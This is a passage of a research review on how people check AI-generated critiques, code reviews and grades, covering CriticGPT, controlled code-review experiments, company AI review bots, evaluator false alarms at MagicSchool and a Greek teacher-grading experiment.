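One part of the CriticGPT study comes close to testing how people review a grade. It used ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. A version of CriticGPT without the search method critiqued many of them. When the model reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the model had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

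The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it doesn't establish a fourfold improvement over the 6% that contractors downgraded without help. If CriticGPT reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the whole set, the same share as without help. The paper doesn't give the share of answers with a reported problem. The critiques could still be a good way to choose which answers to recheck, since each recheck would turn up a poor rating four times as often.

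The contractors who lowered the ratings had also read the critiques, and the paper describes no independent check of their judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor didn't think the critique had revealed a substantial problem. About three out of four complaints a reviewer checked would therefore be minor or wrong.

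A test by McAleese and colleagues also suggests that a list can help when an overall grade is wrong. They trained separate models to give a single probability that a program was good, which is a kind of holistic grade, and took the 10% of cases in which the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these cases. Someone who saw only the confident wrong grade would have had little reason to look for a bug, while a critique would have pointed to it about half the time. Nobody showed the two kinds of output to reviewers, so it is unknown how many would have noticed the difference.

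### No clear gain on competition code

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people make a correct final decision. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition-style programming problems, where one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors read an AI critique of each solution and had to pick the one that worked. They had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code.

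The critiques made no statistically significant difference, although the results slightly favored them. This experiment had a reliable answer key because tests determined which solution was right, unlike OpenAI's abandoned comparison of whole summaries.

The researchers suspect that the critic wasn't good enough for these problems. They had to generate many solutions to get one that passed, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, and it couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions. The critic was also an early model that didn't use the search method.

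False complaints may have done more harm here than in the main study. One solution in each pair was correct, so a claim that it gave wrong answers had to be false. If the critic found fault with both solutions, the contractor had to work out which criticism was real. Contractors had less than half the time that reviewers typically took in the main study, and they could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, so a more capable critic could help considerably.

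## Professional developers who start from an AI review: a controlled experiment

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's code before it becomes part of a product and comments on anything that should change. Rosalia Tufano, Alberto Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how professionals do this when they start from a finished AI review. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review reported more issues than those who started without one, but they found no more of the issues the researchers had planted and didn't save time.

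*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) resembles the CriticGPT study in that the errors were in the work being reviewed, the AI's help was itemized, and nobody saw an overall score. It adds data on how long assisted reviewers took. In one condition, the AI's list of issues was complete and correct, which shows what reviewers do when the AI appears to have missed nothing.

### Three starting points

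Of the 29 participants, 28 were working as developers and one had done so before graduate school. They had 11.4 years of programming experience on average, and 24 had reviewed other people's code and had their own reviewed.

The developers reviewed code from six small programs, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. Each program had a Java and a Python version, with 75 to 528 lines of code. The researchers seeded 48 issues across the twelve versions, from one to seven in each, and avoided anything as obvious as a crash. About 34 of the issues made the code slower or harder to maintain without making it wrong, such as a condition that repeated the same step twice. The rest were functional bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

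The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, each with a different starting point:

- **No review.** The developer wrote the whole review alone.
- **A GPT-4 review.** The researchers asked ChatGPT Plus for a detailed review of the program and passed on the result.
- **A complete review.** The researchers described every seeded issue themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase the text, and told developers that an AI had generated it.

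Developers worked in an ordinary code editor, where they could run the program, delete or change the comments they had received, and add their own. Not everyone finished all three reviews. The researchers selected 72 of the 96 completed reviews so that each starting point had 24 reviews of the same set of programs.

| Average per review, unless stated | No review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
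|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues that developers added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Seeded issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
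| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### More issues, but no more of the seeded ones

Developers who started from a GPT-4 review reported about four more issues than developers working alone, a statistically significant difference. Their reviews were also longer, averaging 28 sentences instead of 16, so the developer who wrote the code has more to read.

The extra issues didn't include more of the seeded ones. Both groups found a median of 50% of those, even though the GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% on average. The developers seem to have added very little to what GPT-4 found.

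If GPT-4's findings had been unrelated to the developers' own, a developer who accepted GPT-4's 42% and then found half of the remaining 58% would have reached 71%, much more than developers given GPT-4's review actually found. Tufano and colleagues interpret the shortfall as people searching less once they had a list, and that could be right. But GPT-4 and the developers may also have noticed the same easy issues, so that combining their findings would have added little however hard people searched.

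The estimate is also imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, a GPT-4 review left the odds of finding a seeded issue almost exactly unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to about double. A developer who finds 50% of the issues alone might therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds with the review. This range is probably too narrow, because the model treats each issue as an independent observation, although each developer looked for several. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that 24 reviews per condition may be too few. The experiment provides no evidence that the GPT-4 reviews improved detection, but it can't rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss.

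The extra issues were less severe, on average, than the seeded ones. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of each issue from 1 (no need to fix it before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. One low-rated GPT-4 comment was a suggestion to add notes explaining a method whose logic it described as sound.

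The two raters rarely gave opposite extremes, but their weighted kappa was only 0.315, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings support the claim that the seeded issues were more serious than the rest. They are weaker evidence that the issues GPT-4 raised were more trivial than those people raised on their own, because the averages differ by just 0.2 and the middle half of the ratings covers the same range for both.

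### Whether a list narrows the search

Tufano and colleagues argue that reviewers focus on the places the AI has flagged. Their main evidence is the number of distinct lines that received comments across the 24 reviews in each condition: 484 when developers worked alone, 407 when they had the complete review, and 371 when they had a GPT-4 review.

Individual developers with AI help didn't comment on significantly fewer lines, but they chose the same lines as each other more often. Three developers who reviewed the Java number converter without AI help raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, compared with three such issues for three developers who started from the GPT-4 review.

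Some of this overlap follows from the design, because everyone who received a GPT-4 review of a given program received the same one, and they kept most of it. These shared comments make the reviews less varied even if each person searches the rest of the code just as thoroughly. Counting the lines of code covered by developers' own comments would better test whether they had stopped looking elsewhere.

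The number of issues that developers added is a rough measure of whether a list made them search less. Those with the complete review added 5.6 issues to the four they received. Developers working alone reported 7.7 issues, and if they found about half of the four seeded ones, around 5.7 of their issues were not seeded. By this estimate, a complete list of the seeded issues hardly affected how many other issues people found. Developers with a GPT-4 review added only 4.7, but GPT-4's longer list had probably already covered some issues they would have found alone. The experiment shows that a list makes reviewers more alike, but it's less clear that it makes them search less.

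The lost variety matters most when several people review the same code. Two developers who each find half the seeded issues independently would find 75% between them. If both instead start from the same AI review, keep the 42% it contains, and each find enough others to reach 50%, they would find only about 57% between them, even if those additions are independent. The averages are too uncertain to treat this as a prediction, but a second reviewer adds much less when both start from the same list.

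### A correct list still takes time to check

Developers given the complete review kept nearly all of its comments, but they took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for developers working alone. They spent five of the extra 15 minutes reading and writing comments (17 minutes against 12) and the other ten on activities such as inspecting or running the code. This fits the researchers' explanation that people have to understand each comment and then check it against the code.

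None of the time differences was statistically significant. The researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timing records as clear measurement errors, leaving about 20 per condition. With so few, a handful of slow reviewers can create a gap like this one. That may have happened in the GPT-4 group, whose mean time was 14 minutes longer than the unaided group's but whose median was only five minutes longer. The experiment doesn't establish that AI reviews slow people down, but it provides no evidence that they save time.

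The programs had an average of four seeded issues each. Developers working alone found about two in 42 minutes, while those with the complete review reported all four in 57 minutes. A reviewer who cares mainly about missed errors might accept the extra time.

A trial at Meta gives a more precise estimate of how much time reading AI output adds to a review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that proposes code changes in response to human reviewers' comments. In a randomized trial, showing these proposals to reviewers increased the time that code spent in review by 5.5%, which was statistically significant. After Meta collapsed the proposals so that reviewers had to choose to see them, the increase was 0.4% and no longer significant. The AI proposed fixes and didn't look for errors, so these percentages don't apply to AI reviews, but reviews took longer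 even when people only looked at the proposals and never accepted or rejected them.

Developers' confidence in their reviews hardly changed. Those with the complete review usually reported every seeded issue and rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5, while those working alone found about half the issues and rated theirs at 3.5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how many issues they missed.

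### Why accepted comments don't reveal false alarms

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues in a GPT-4 review. This figure seems to be the average of each review's percentage, because developers kept an average of 7.1 issues out of 8.8, which is 81%. The gap suggests that they discarded a larger share of long lists than of short ones. The lists varied greatly in length. GPT-4 reported no issues in the Python stopwatch, which had four seeded issues, and 14 in the Java maze generator, which had one.

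Tufano and colleagues describe the kept comments as ones the reviewers considered valid. They had outside developers rate how severe the issues were, but they didn't establish which of GPT-4's comments were false, so it's unknown how many false comments the reviewers kept or how many correct ones they deleted.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that 89% of such comments deserve to stay. ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes from public projects and raised many issues that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. The researchers inspected these issues and found that only about 40% pointed to meaningful problems. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the code was different and the 40% excludes issues that people had also raised. A comment can also be true without being meaningful. Still, the share of comments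 that reviewers accept might be much higher than the share that are useful.

The complete review can't show whether developers checked the comments, because all of them were true. A developer who checked each comment carefully would have submitted the same four comments as one who approved them all without reading them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to add false comments, such as a warning about a hexadecimal conversion that already uses the right base, and count how many of these developers deleted. Every program in the experiment also had a known error, as in the CriticGPT study.

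### Before or after the manual pass

Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI review only as a further check, after a person has inspected the code alone, but they didn't test that order. The argument for it is that reviewers would record their own findings before seeing the AI's list, so the list couldn't stop them from finding anything. If the AI's findings and the person's were unrelated, and the reviewer accepted every correct AI comment, the total would reach 71%. If the AI mostly found what the person had already found, the total would stay near 50%. In either case, the reviewer would spend the full time on a manual review and then have to check the AI's list.

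An earlier experiment suggests that seeing someone else's comments first does less harm than this advice implies. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers each review one of two short pieces of Java code. Each piece had three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly by a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers recorded which developers found the other two bugs.

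| Bug still to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1: same type as in the comment (missing input that crashes the program) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Code 1: other type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Code 2: same type as in the comment (wrong result in a special case) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Code 2: other type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Developers don't usually check whether a function's inputs are missing, because they expect whoever calls the function to have done so. A comment about one such bug reminded them to look for another, and 62% found it, compared with 12% of those who didn't see the comment. Developers who saw the comment were therefore about five times as likely to find the bug. Spadini and colleagues describe them as 12 times more likely, but 12 is the ratio of the odds. Since only two developers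 found the bug without the comment, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to distract people from the other type of bug. They found no significant sign of this and concluded that there was no reason to hide earlier comments from reviewers. In both pieces of code, though, a smaller share of developers found the other type of bug when they saw the comment. Overall, 27 of 43 (63%) found it with the comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without. That difference could easily be chance, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of about 11. A moderate distraction effect would fit these results as well as no effect would.

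The help was also very different from an AI review. Developers saw one correct comment that seemed to come from a colleague, so they had almost nothing to verify and good reason to keep searching. The GPT-4 reviews averaged nearly nine issues and could look complete. Spadini and colleagues' result is good evidence that a single correct comment can prompt people to look for an unfamiliar kind of error, but it doesn't show that a long list is equally harmless.

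Reviewers who first check the code manually can still benefit from the AI's reminders if they search the code again after reading its comments. For example, if the AI points out one missing input check, they can look for others. This takes even more time, and reviewers who feel finished may not do it.

Developers seem to like starting from an AI review. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar review two real code changes. An AI assistant gave them a summary and possible problems at the start of one review and only answered questions in the other. The researchers designed the question-only version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' finding about attention.

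Most participants preferred to get the AI's review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. One worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The same person proposed that the AI first summarize what the code does, then let the developer look for problems before suggesting any others. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues collected opinions and didn't count errors, so the preference for an early AI review isn't evidence that it helps people catch more of them.

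For now, reviewing manually first is a sensible precaution when a missed error would have serious consequences, but no experiment described here has compared the two orders directly. Such an experiment would need to give both groups the same total time. Otherwise, the group that reviews manually first could find more errors because it spends longer looking.

### Stronger AI reviewers and newer experiments

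The GPT-4 reviews were weak by current standards. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, current models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Rejecting a buggy program is easier than listing every issue in it, including those that only affect maintenance, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 42% for GPT-4. But they suggest that current models would find many more of the functional bugs.

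A review from a current model would still differ from the complete review, because current models also flag correct code. Developers today would often start from a list that contains most of the real bugs along with some false ones. Neither AI condition in the 2024 experiment represents that situation well, because one list missed more than half the seeded issues and the other had no false comments. A better list could raise detection, as the complete review did, but it could also give developers more reason to trust its false comments.

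No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2024 design with a newer model. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still cited the 2024 experiment as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on how to present AI reviews, including whether people verify the AI's output before acting on it.

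A newer experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), did compare a single verdict with an itemized review. In it, 34 people each used three versions of an AI reviewer to decide whether to accept real changes to a Python project. One version showed only a recommendation to accept or reject the change, the simplest form of holistic grade. Another added a list of review comments. The third also marked the lines that had most influenced the recommendation and explained why.

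People agreed with the AI most often when they saw its recommendation and comments, in 89.22% of decisions. That is 91 out of 102, if each person judged three changes with each version. They agreed less often when they also saw the additional explanations, although they rated that version the most trustworthy, at 3.99 out of 5. Trust and agreement were lowest when people saw only the recommendation. The time they took didn't differ significantly across versions.

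Gao and colleagues suggest that the fullest explanations may have led developers to question the AI more often. The experiment shows that adding comments to a bare verdict can make people more likely to follow it. The reported agreement rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show which version helped people catch more errors.

Participants also explained their decisions, most often by citing the code's readability or correctness. When the AI gave only a recommendation, nobody cited agreement with the AI as a reason, although they often followed its recommendation.

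## AI code review in companies: which comments people act on

Companies now use AI reviewers on everyday pull requests (code changes submitted for review), so there are records of what developers did with hundreds of thousands of AI comments. GitHub has reported 60 million reviews by its Copilot tool alone, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). Published figures for how often developers act on AI comments range from about a sixth to three quarters, but they don't measure how many of the comments were right.

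### Beko's review bot

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-4 review bot at Beko, a multinational home appliance maker. Across ten projects, 238 staff had access to the bot. The researchers analyzed three projects with 94 developers and 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of which came after the bot was introduced. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, and human reviewers left about 0.3.

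Beko later required authors to label every comment "Resolved" if they had implemented the suggestion, "Won't Fix" if the comment was faulty or impossible to implement, or "Closed" if they had skipped it for some other reason. Of 1,408 labeled bot comments, 73.8% were "Resolved" and 21.3% were "Won't Fix". The resolved share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have marked suggestions "Resolved" without implementing them. The number of commits (saved sets of code changes) gives some reason to suspect this. About 1,039 comments were labeled "Resolved", but the paper counts only 157 commits after review comments. Pull requests averaged 3.65 comments, so 157 commits would account for about 570 comments even if each commit addressed every comment on a different pull request. The gap doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, though,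 because the commit count may leave out pull requests on which no person commented.

The average time from opening a pull request to closing it rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two projects and fell by about half in the third, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. The study had no comparison group without the bot, and much of the data came from the summer, when more developers were on vacation. Some of the extra time may also have gone into fixing real problems.

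Of 22 developers who answered a general survey, 14 saw a minor improvement in code quality. Some complained that the bot made comments outside the scope of their task and reported mistakes that weren't there. Another complaint was that it reviewed every fix again and mostly produced redundant remarks. One developer worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported anything wrong. The same concern led Tufano and colleagues to recommend a manual review first.

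### Ericsson's trial and Atlassian's rollout

For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers to use a review tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. Two used it regularly, five sometimes and two only once, so some had little basis for an opinion. Developers said that unsatisfactory reviews sometimes just explained the code (four developers), focused on irrelevant areas (three) or were factually wrong (two). The tool used small open models such as Code Llama, which are far weaker than current ones. The trial had only nine participants and did not count errors, so it shows little beyond their mixed opinions.

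The software company Atlassian deployed its own AI reviewer much more widely, and the tool wrote over 54,000 comments in a year (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *RovoDev Code Reviewer*). Over one week in July 2025, developers changed the commented lines after 38.7% of AI comments and 44.45% of human ones. The human figure is a useful baseline because more than half of colleagues' comments didn't lead to such a change either.

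At Atlassian, pull requests with AI comments closed in a median of 14.4 hours, compared with 20.7 hours for those without. They also had fewer human comments, averaging 2.9 compared with 4.5. Atlassian didn't assign the comments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but closing times and human comments also fell across the company after the rollout. As in the experiments, fewer human comments could mean that the AI had covered the same points or that people were searching less.

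### The same behavior, counted five ways

Researchers have also studied AI comments on public GitHub projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often someone marked the discussion of a comment as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It counted a suggestion as adopted only if the developer's next version of the reviewed lines moved closer to the AI's code and the change was still there when the code was merged.

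| Source | AI comments counted | What counts as acting on one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | 1,408 at Beko | author chose "Resolved" | 73.8% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 45,668 by Copilot | someone closed the discussion | 72.9% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | one week at Atlassian | developer changed the commented lines | 38.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | 31,073 by CodeRabbit that got a reply | reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
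| Zhong and colleagues | 88,011 with suggested code | merged code moved toward the suggestion | 16.6% |

The tools, projects and definitions all differ, and the highest rates come from the two measures that require only a click. Those measures may overstate how often people act on comments, but strict definitions can miss useful comments. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 24.0% of these cases, the AI had found a real problem and the developer fixed it another way. Another 28.7% of the suggestions were incorrect. The suggestions counted as not adopted therefore include both useful warnings and false ones.

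### Why an accepted comment may be wrong and a rejected one right

A developer may accept a harmless nitpick because renaming a variable takes less time than disputing the comment. Laboratory raters found many nitpicks in CriticGPT's critiques, and a company that tracks acceptance would count each accepted one as a success. Accepted suggestions can also make code worse. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, adopted AI suggestions added more branching logic and more statements than adopted human suggestions did.

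Rejection of a comment is just as ambiguous. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit warned that a program might load new pages forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether another page exists, so there was no problem. The reply is probably correct, but a developer who misunderstood the server could have written the same thing. For most of the data, GPT-5.1 sorted the comments using only the comment and the reply, so "false positive" means the developer considered the comment false.

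Comments that get no reply are even harder to interpret. CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments in these projects, and only about 9% got a reply. Developers called 7,570 comments false positives, which is 24% of those with replies and 2% of all comments. The real share of false positives could be well above 2%, since developers may ignore a false comment without replying.

Developers also leave correct comments open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), developers addressed only 17 of the 570 comments that one tool left on pull requests they closed without merging. Some of the comments they didn't address may have been right about code that nobody needed anymore.

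A developer may sincerely mark a comment "resolved" when the repair is incomplete. In an example from Alenezi (2026), *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, a reviewer points out that a function accepts −3 when it should reject every quantity below one. The developer adds a check for negative numbers, so the function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A later edit elsewhere in the program can also bring back a bug that had been completely fixed.

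The most serious gap is that missed bugs leave no record. An AI reviewer that pointed out one obvious typo in each pull request and overlooked everything else could have an acceptance rate of 100%. Companies risk moving in that direction when they tune their tools for acceptance. Atlassian trained a filter on more than 50,000 past comments to predict which comments developers would act on, and its tool posts only those that pass. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, developers are less likely to act right away on comments about design, which often require broader changes. A filter like this could therefore hide an important design flaw.

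### What would turn acceptance into error rates

Experts would have to judge a random sample of comments, including accepted, rejected and unanswered ones, without knowing what the developer did. Suppose that developers act on 60 of 100 AI comments, and experts then find that 55 of the 100 were right:

| | Developer acts on it | Developer rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment right | 45 | 10 | 55 |
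| Comment wrong | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The developers caught 30 of the AI's 45 errors, a detection rate of 67%. They rejected 10 of its 55 correct comments, a false-alarm rate of 18%. If they had instead accepted 35 correct comments and 25 incorrect ones, the acceptance rate would still be 60%, but the detection rate would fall to 44% and the false-alarm rate would double to 36%.

Expert judgments of AI comments cover only the bugs that the AI mentioned. To find others, researchers could trace later bug reports to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. If each correct comment in the example concerned a different bug, and 30 more bugs were found after release, developers would have fixed 45 of 85 known bugs after an AI comment, or 53%. The true rate would be lower, because some bugs are never reported.

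Alenezi proposes checking whether repairs worked by writing a test for each review comment and rerunning it whenever the code it depends on changes. In artificial code histories, tests written from the comments alone wrongly passed 13% of versions that still had the problem, but they detected 88% of the cases in which a fixed problem came back. Real projects are messier, so these rates may not hold there.

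Researchers can also start with code they know to be wrong. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) does this with AI reviewers. Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews, so the comments and the final verdict need separate scores. In those 16 cases, the comments would have given a person a warning that the verdict alone did not, and a chance to overrule it, although the experiment didn't include human readers.

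### When almost every flag is false

False comments take up reviewers' time even when reviewers correctly reject them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at MagicSchool AI, which makes chatbots and lesson-planning tools for schools. The company checks its products' responses with AI evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. An evaluator returns "pass" or "fail" with a reason, and analysts review the "fail" verdicts to decide whether a product needs to change. The analysts therefore check itemized AI verdicts on the company's own AI output, not on students' work.

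Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI model failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model could have been wrong, but when the team checked 4,002 flags from 2,482 artificial test cases using fixed rules and human judgment, it concluded that only 24 were correct. A vendor's update to the underlying model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the products hadn't become worse.

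The team chose an AI model for each evaluator and ran many of the evaluators repeatedly, up to five times each, counting a failure only if every run agreed. It also rewrote most of the rubrics. Some now require a failure to be unambiguous or to affect most of the response. For 11 of the 21 evaluators, the team stopped letting a single checklist item trigger a failure and told the model to judge the response as a whole.

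MagicSchool's evaluator for excessive praise shows how checklists caused false alarms. It used to fail any response with three or more phrases of strong praise close together, including warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. Under the new rubric, the count can support a failure but can't cause one alone. Each extra trigger on a checklist adds another chance of a false alarm, just as a longer critique has more chances to include a false claim. MagicSchool kept a separate verdict for each kind of failure but now reaches many of them more holistically.

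| On the 2,482 test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Flags to read per real failure (calculated) | 167 | 2 |

At one minute per flag, an analyst would need about 67 hours to read the old flags and an hour and a half to read the new ones. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't measure analysts' time. They also didn't test each change separately, so we don't know how much the simpler checklists contributed. They tuned the evaluators on the same test cases, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new ones.

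Requiring every run to agree can hide real failures. If one run catches a moderate failure 80% of the time, three independent runs all catch it only 51% of the time. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. Each old evaluator had caught between 73% and 100%. The team had also tightened nine rubrics to target priority failures, which makes the gain less surprising. But the team deliberately made the severe failures unmistakable, so the evaluators may still miss many moderate ones.

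Too many false flags might also make people check each one less carefully. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test this, and they cite research on product warnings in which frequent warnings could make people more vigilant. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked how they had responded to AI comments, 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid and 56% said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones.

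These answers don't show how often or how well developers checked. In the same survey, 35% of those asked said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code, although busier developers may have been more likely to use it.

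## Teachers checking a single wrong score: a 2026 randomized experiment

A teacher who receives only a suggested score has to judge the whole piece of work, whereas a developer can check AI comments one at a time. Goulas and colleagues gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which was three points above or below the fair score. On average, the teachers' own scores were closer to the fair score than the suggestion was, but still 1.4 to 1.9 points away. When the suggestion was too low, teachers scored further from the fair score if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague.

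Unlike in the experiments on summaries and code, the error was in the grade itself, and the grade was holistic.

### One exercise in four versions

Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The student's answer had five parts, and a list showed whether each was correct. In the harsh scenario, four parts were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the suggested score of 5 was too low. In the lenient scenario, only one part was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the same 5 was too high. The experiment randomly varied which scenario a teacher saw and whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

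The frontier models in the Cambridge-led study of undergraduate essays made errors in the same directions, but 张 reports that they took only a few points off an essay worth 75 out of 100. An error of three points out of ten should be much easier to notice.

Teachers then gave the exercise their own score from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap":

gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

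In the harsh scenario, a teacher who leaves the score at 5 has a gap of |5 − 8| = 3. A teacher who raises it to 6 has a gap of 2. A teacher who raises it to 10 also has a gap of 2, because the measure ignores whether the final score is too low or too high.

### A larger gap for harsh AI scores

| Average gap in points | Colleague's score | AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
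| Harsh scenario (fair score 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient scenario (fair score 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

If the teachers had left the score unchanged, each would have had a gap of 3. Their review therefore removed about half of the error in the harsh scenario (54% with the colleague label and 47% with the AI label) and less in the lenient one (36% and 40%, respectively).

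The gap for harsh scores was 22% larger under the AI label, which doesn't mean that teachers missed 22% more errors. The figure is the difference of 0.300 points, adjusted for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, divided by 1.384. The interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 8% to 36%. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%. The AI label probably made teachers correct harsh scores less, by around 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

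For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two scenarios when they analyzed both together. The separate estimates are weaker evidence of this, since they differ by 0.41 points with a standard error of about 0.28 if the two groups are independent.

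*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the trial's public registry entry, doesn't make clear whether the researchers expected this difference. It describes a plan to compare how close 600 teachers stayed to the first grader's score under each label. It mentions different scenarios but no separate analysis of harsh and lenient scores. Averaged over both scenarios, the label's effect on the gap would be about 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. Analyzing harsh and lenient scores separately is sensible, but the main finding depends on it and needs a replication.

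The effect for harsh scores was statistically significant among teachers under 51, teachers with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and teachers who felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because some of the groups' intervals overlap.

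### How many teachers kept the 5

Goulas and colleagues write that teachers let a harsh AI score stand "notably more often" than a harsh score from a colleague. But the main article doesn't report how many teachers left the score at 5, and readers can't work that number out from the average gap.

The average gaps set an upper limit on the share of teachers who kept the wrong score. Every teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, so if half of all teachers had kept it, the average gap would be at least 1.5. By this reasoning, at most 46% of teachers kept a colleague's harsh score and at most 53% kept an AI's. For lenient scores, the limits are 64% for a colleague's and 60% for an AI's.

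The real shares could be much lower. An average gap of 1.5 in the harsh scenario could mean that half the teachers kept the 5 and half corrected it to 8, or that half gave a 6 and half gave a 7, in which case everyone noticed a problem and nobody fully corrected it. The AI label may have led more teachers to accept the score, or led them to change it by less. Without the individual scores or a cutoff for what counts as a correction, the experiment doesn't provide a detection rate.

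Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested score of 5, but the experiment can't show how strongly, because no group graded the same exercise without a suggestion. Teachers' scores vary even without one. On a sample exercise that they graded beforehand, their scores had a standard deviation of more than two points, although teachers of different subjects graded different exercises.

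General generosity could also explain why the gaps were larger in the lenient scenario. A teacher who likes to reward effort would move toward the fair score of 8 in the harsh scenario, but away from the fair score of 2 in the lenient one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a better design for measuring anchoring, though it tests AI judges. It includes a random earlier score in some judgments and none in others, so the researchers can see how much the earlier score changes the result.

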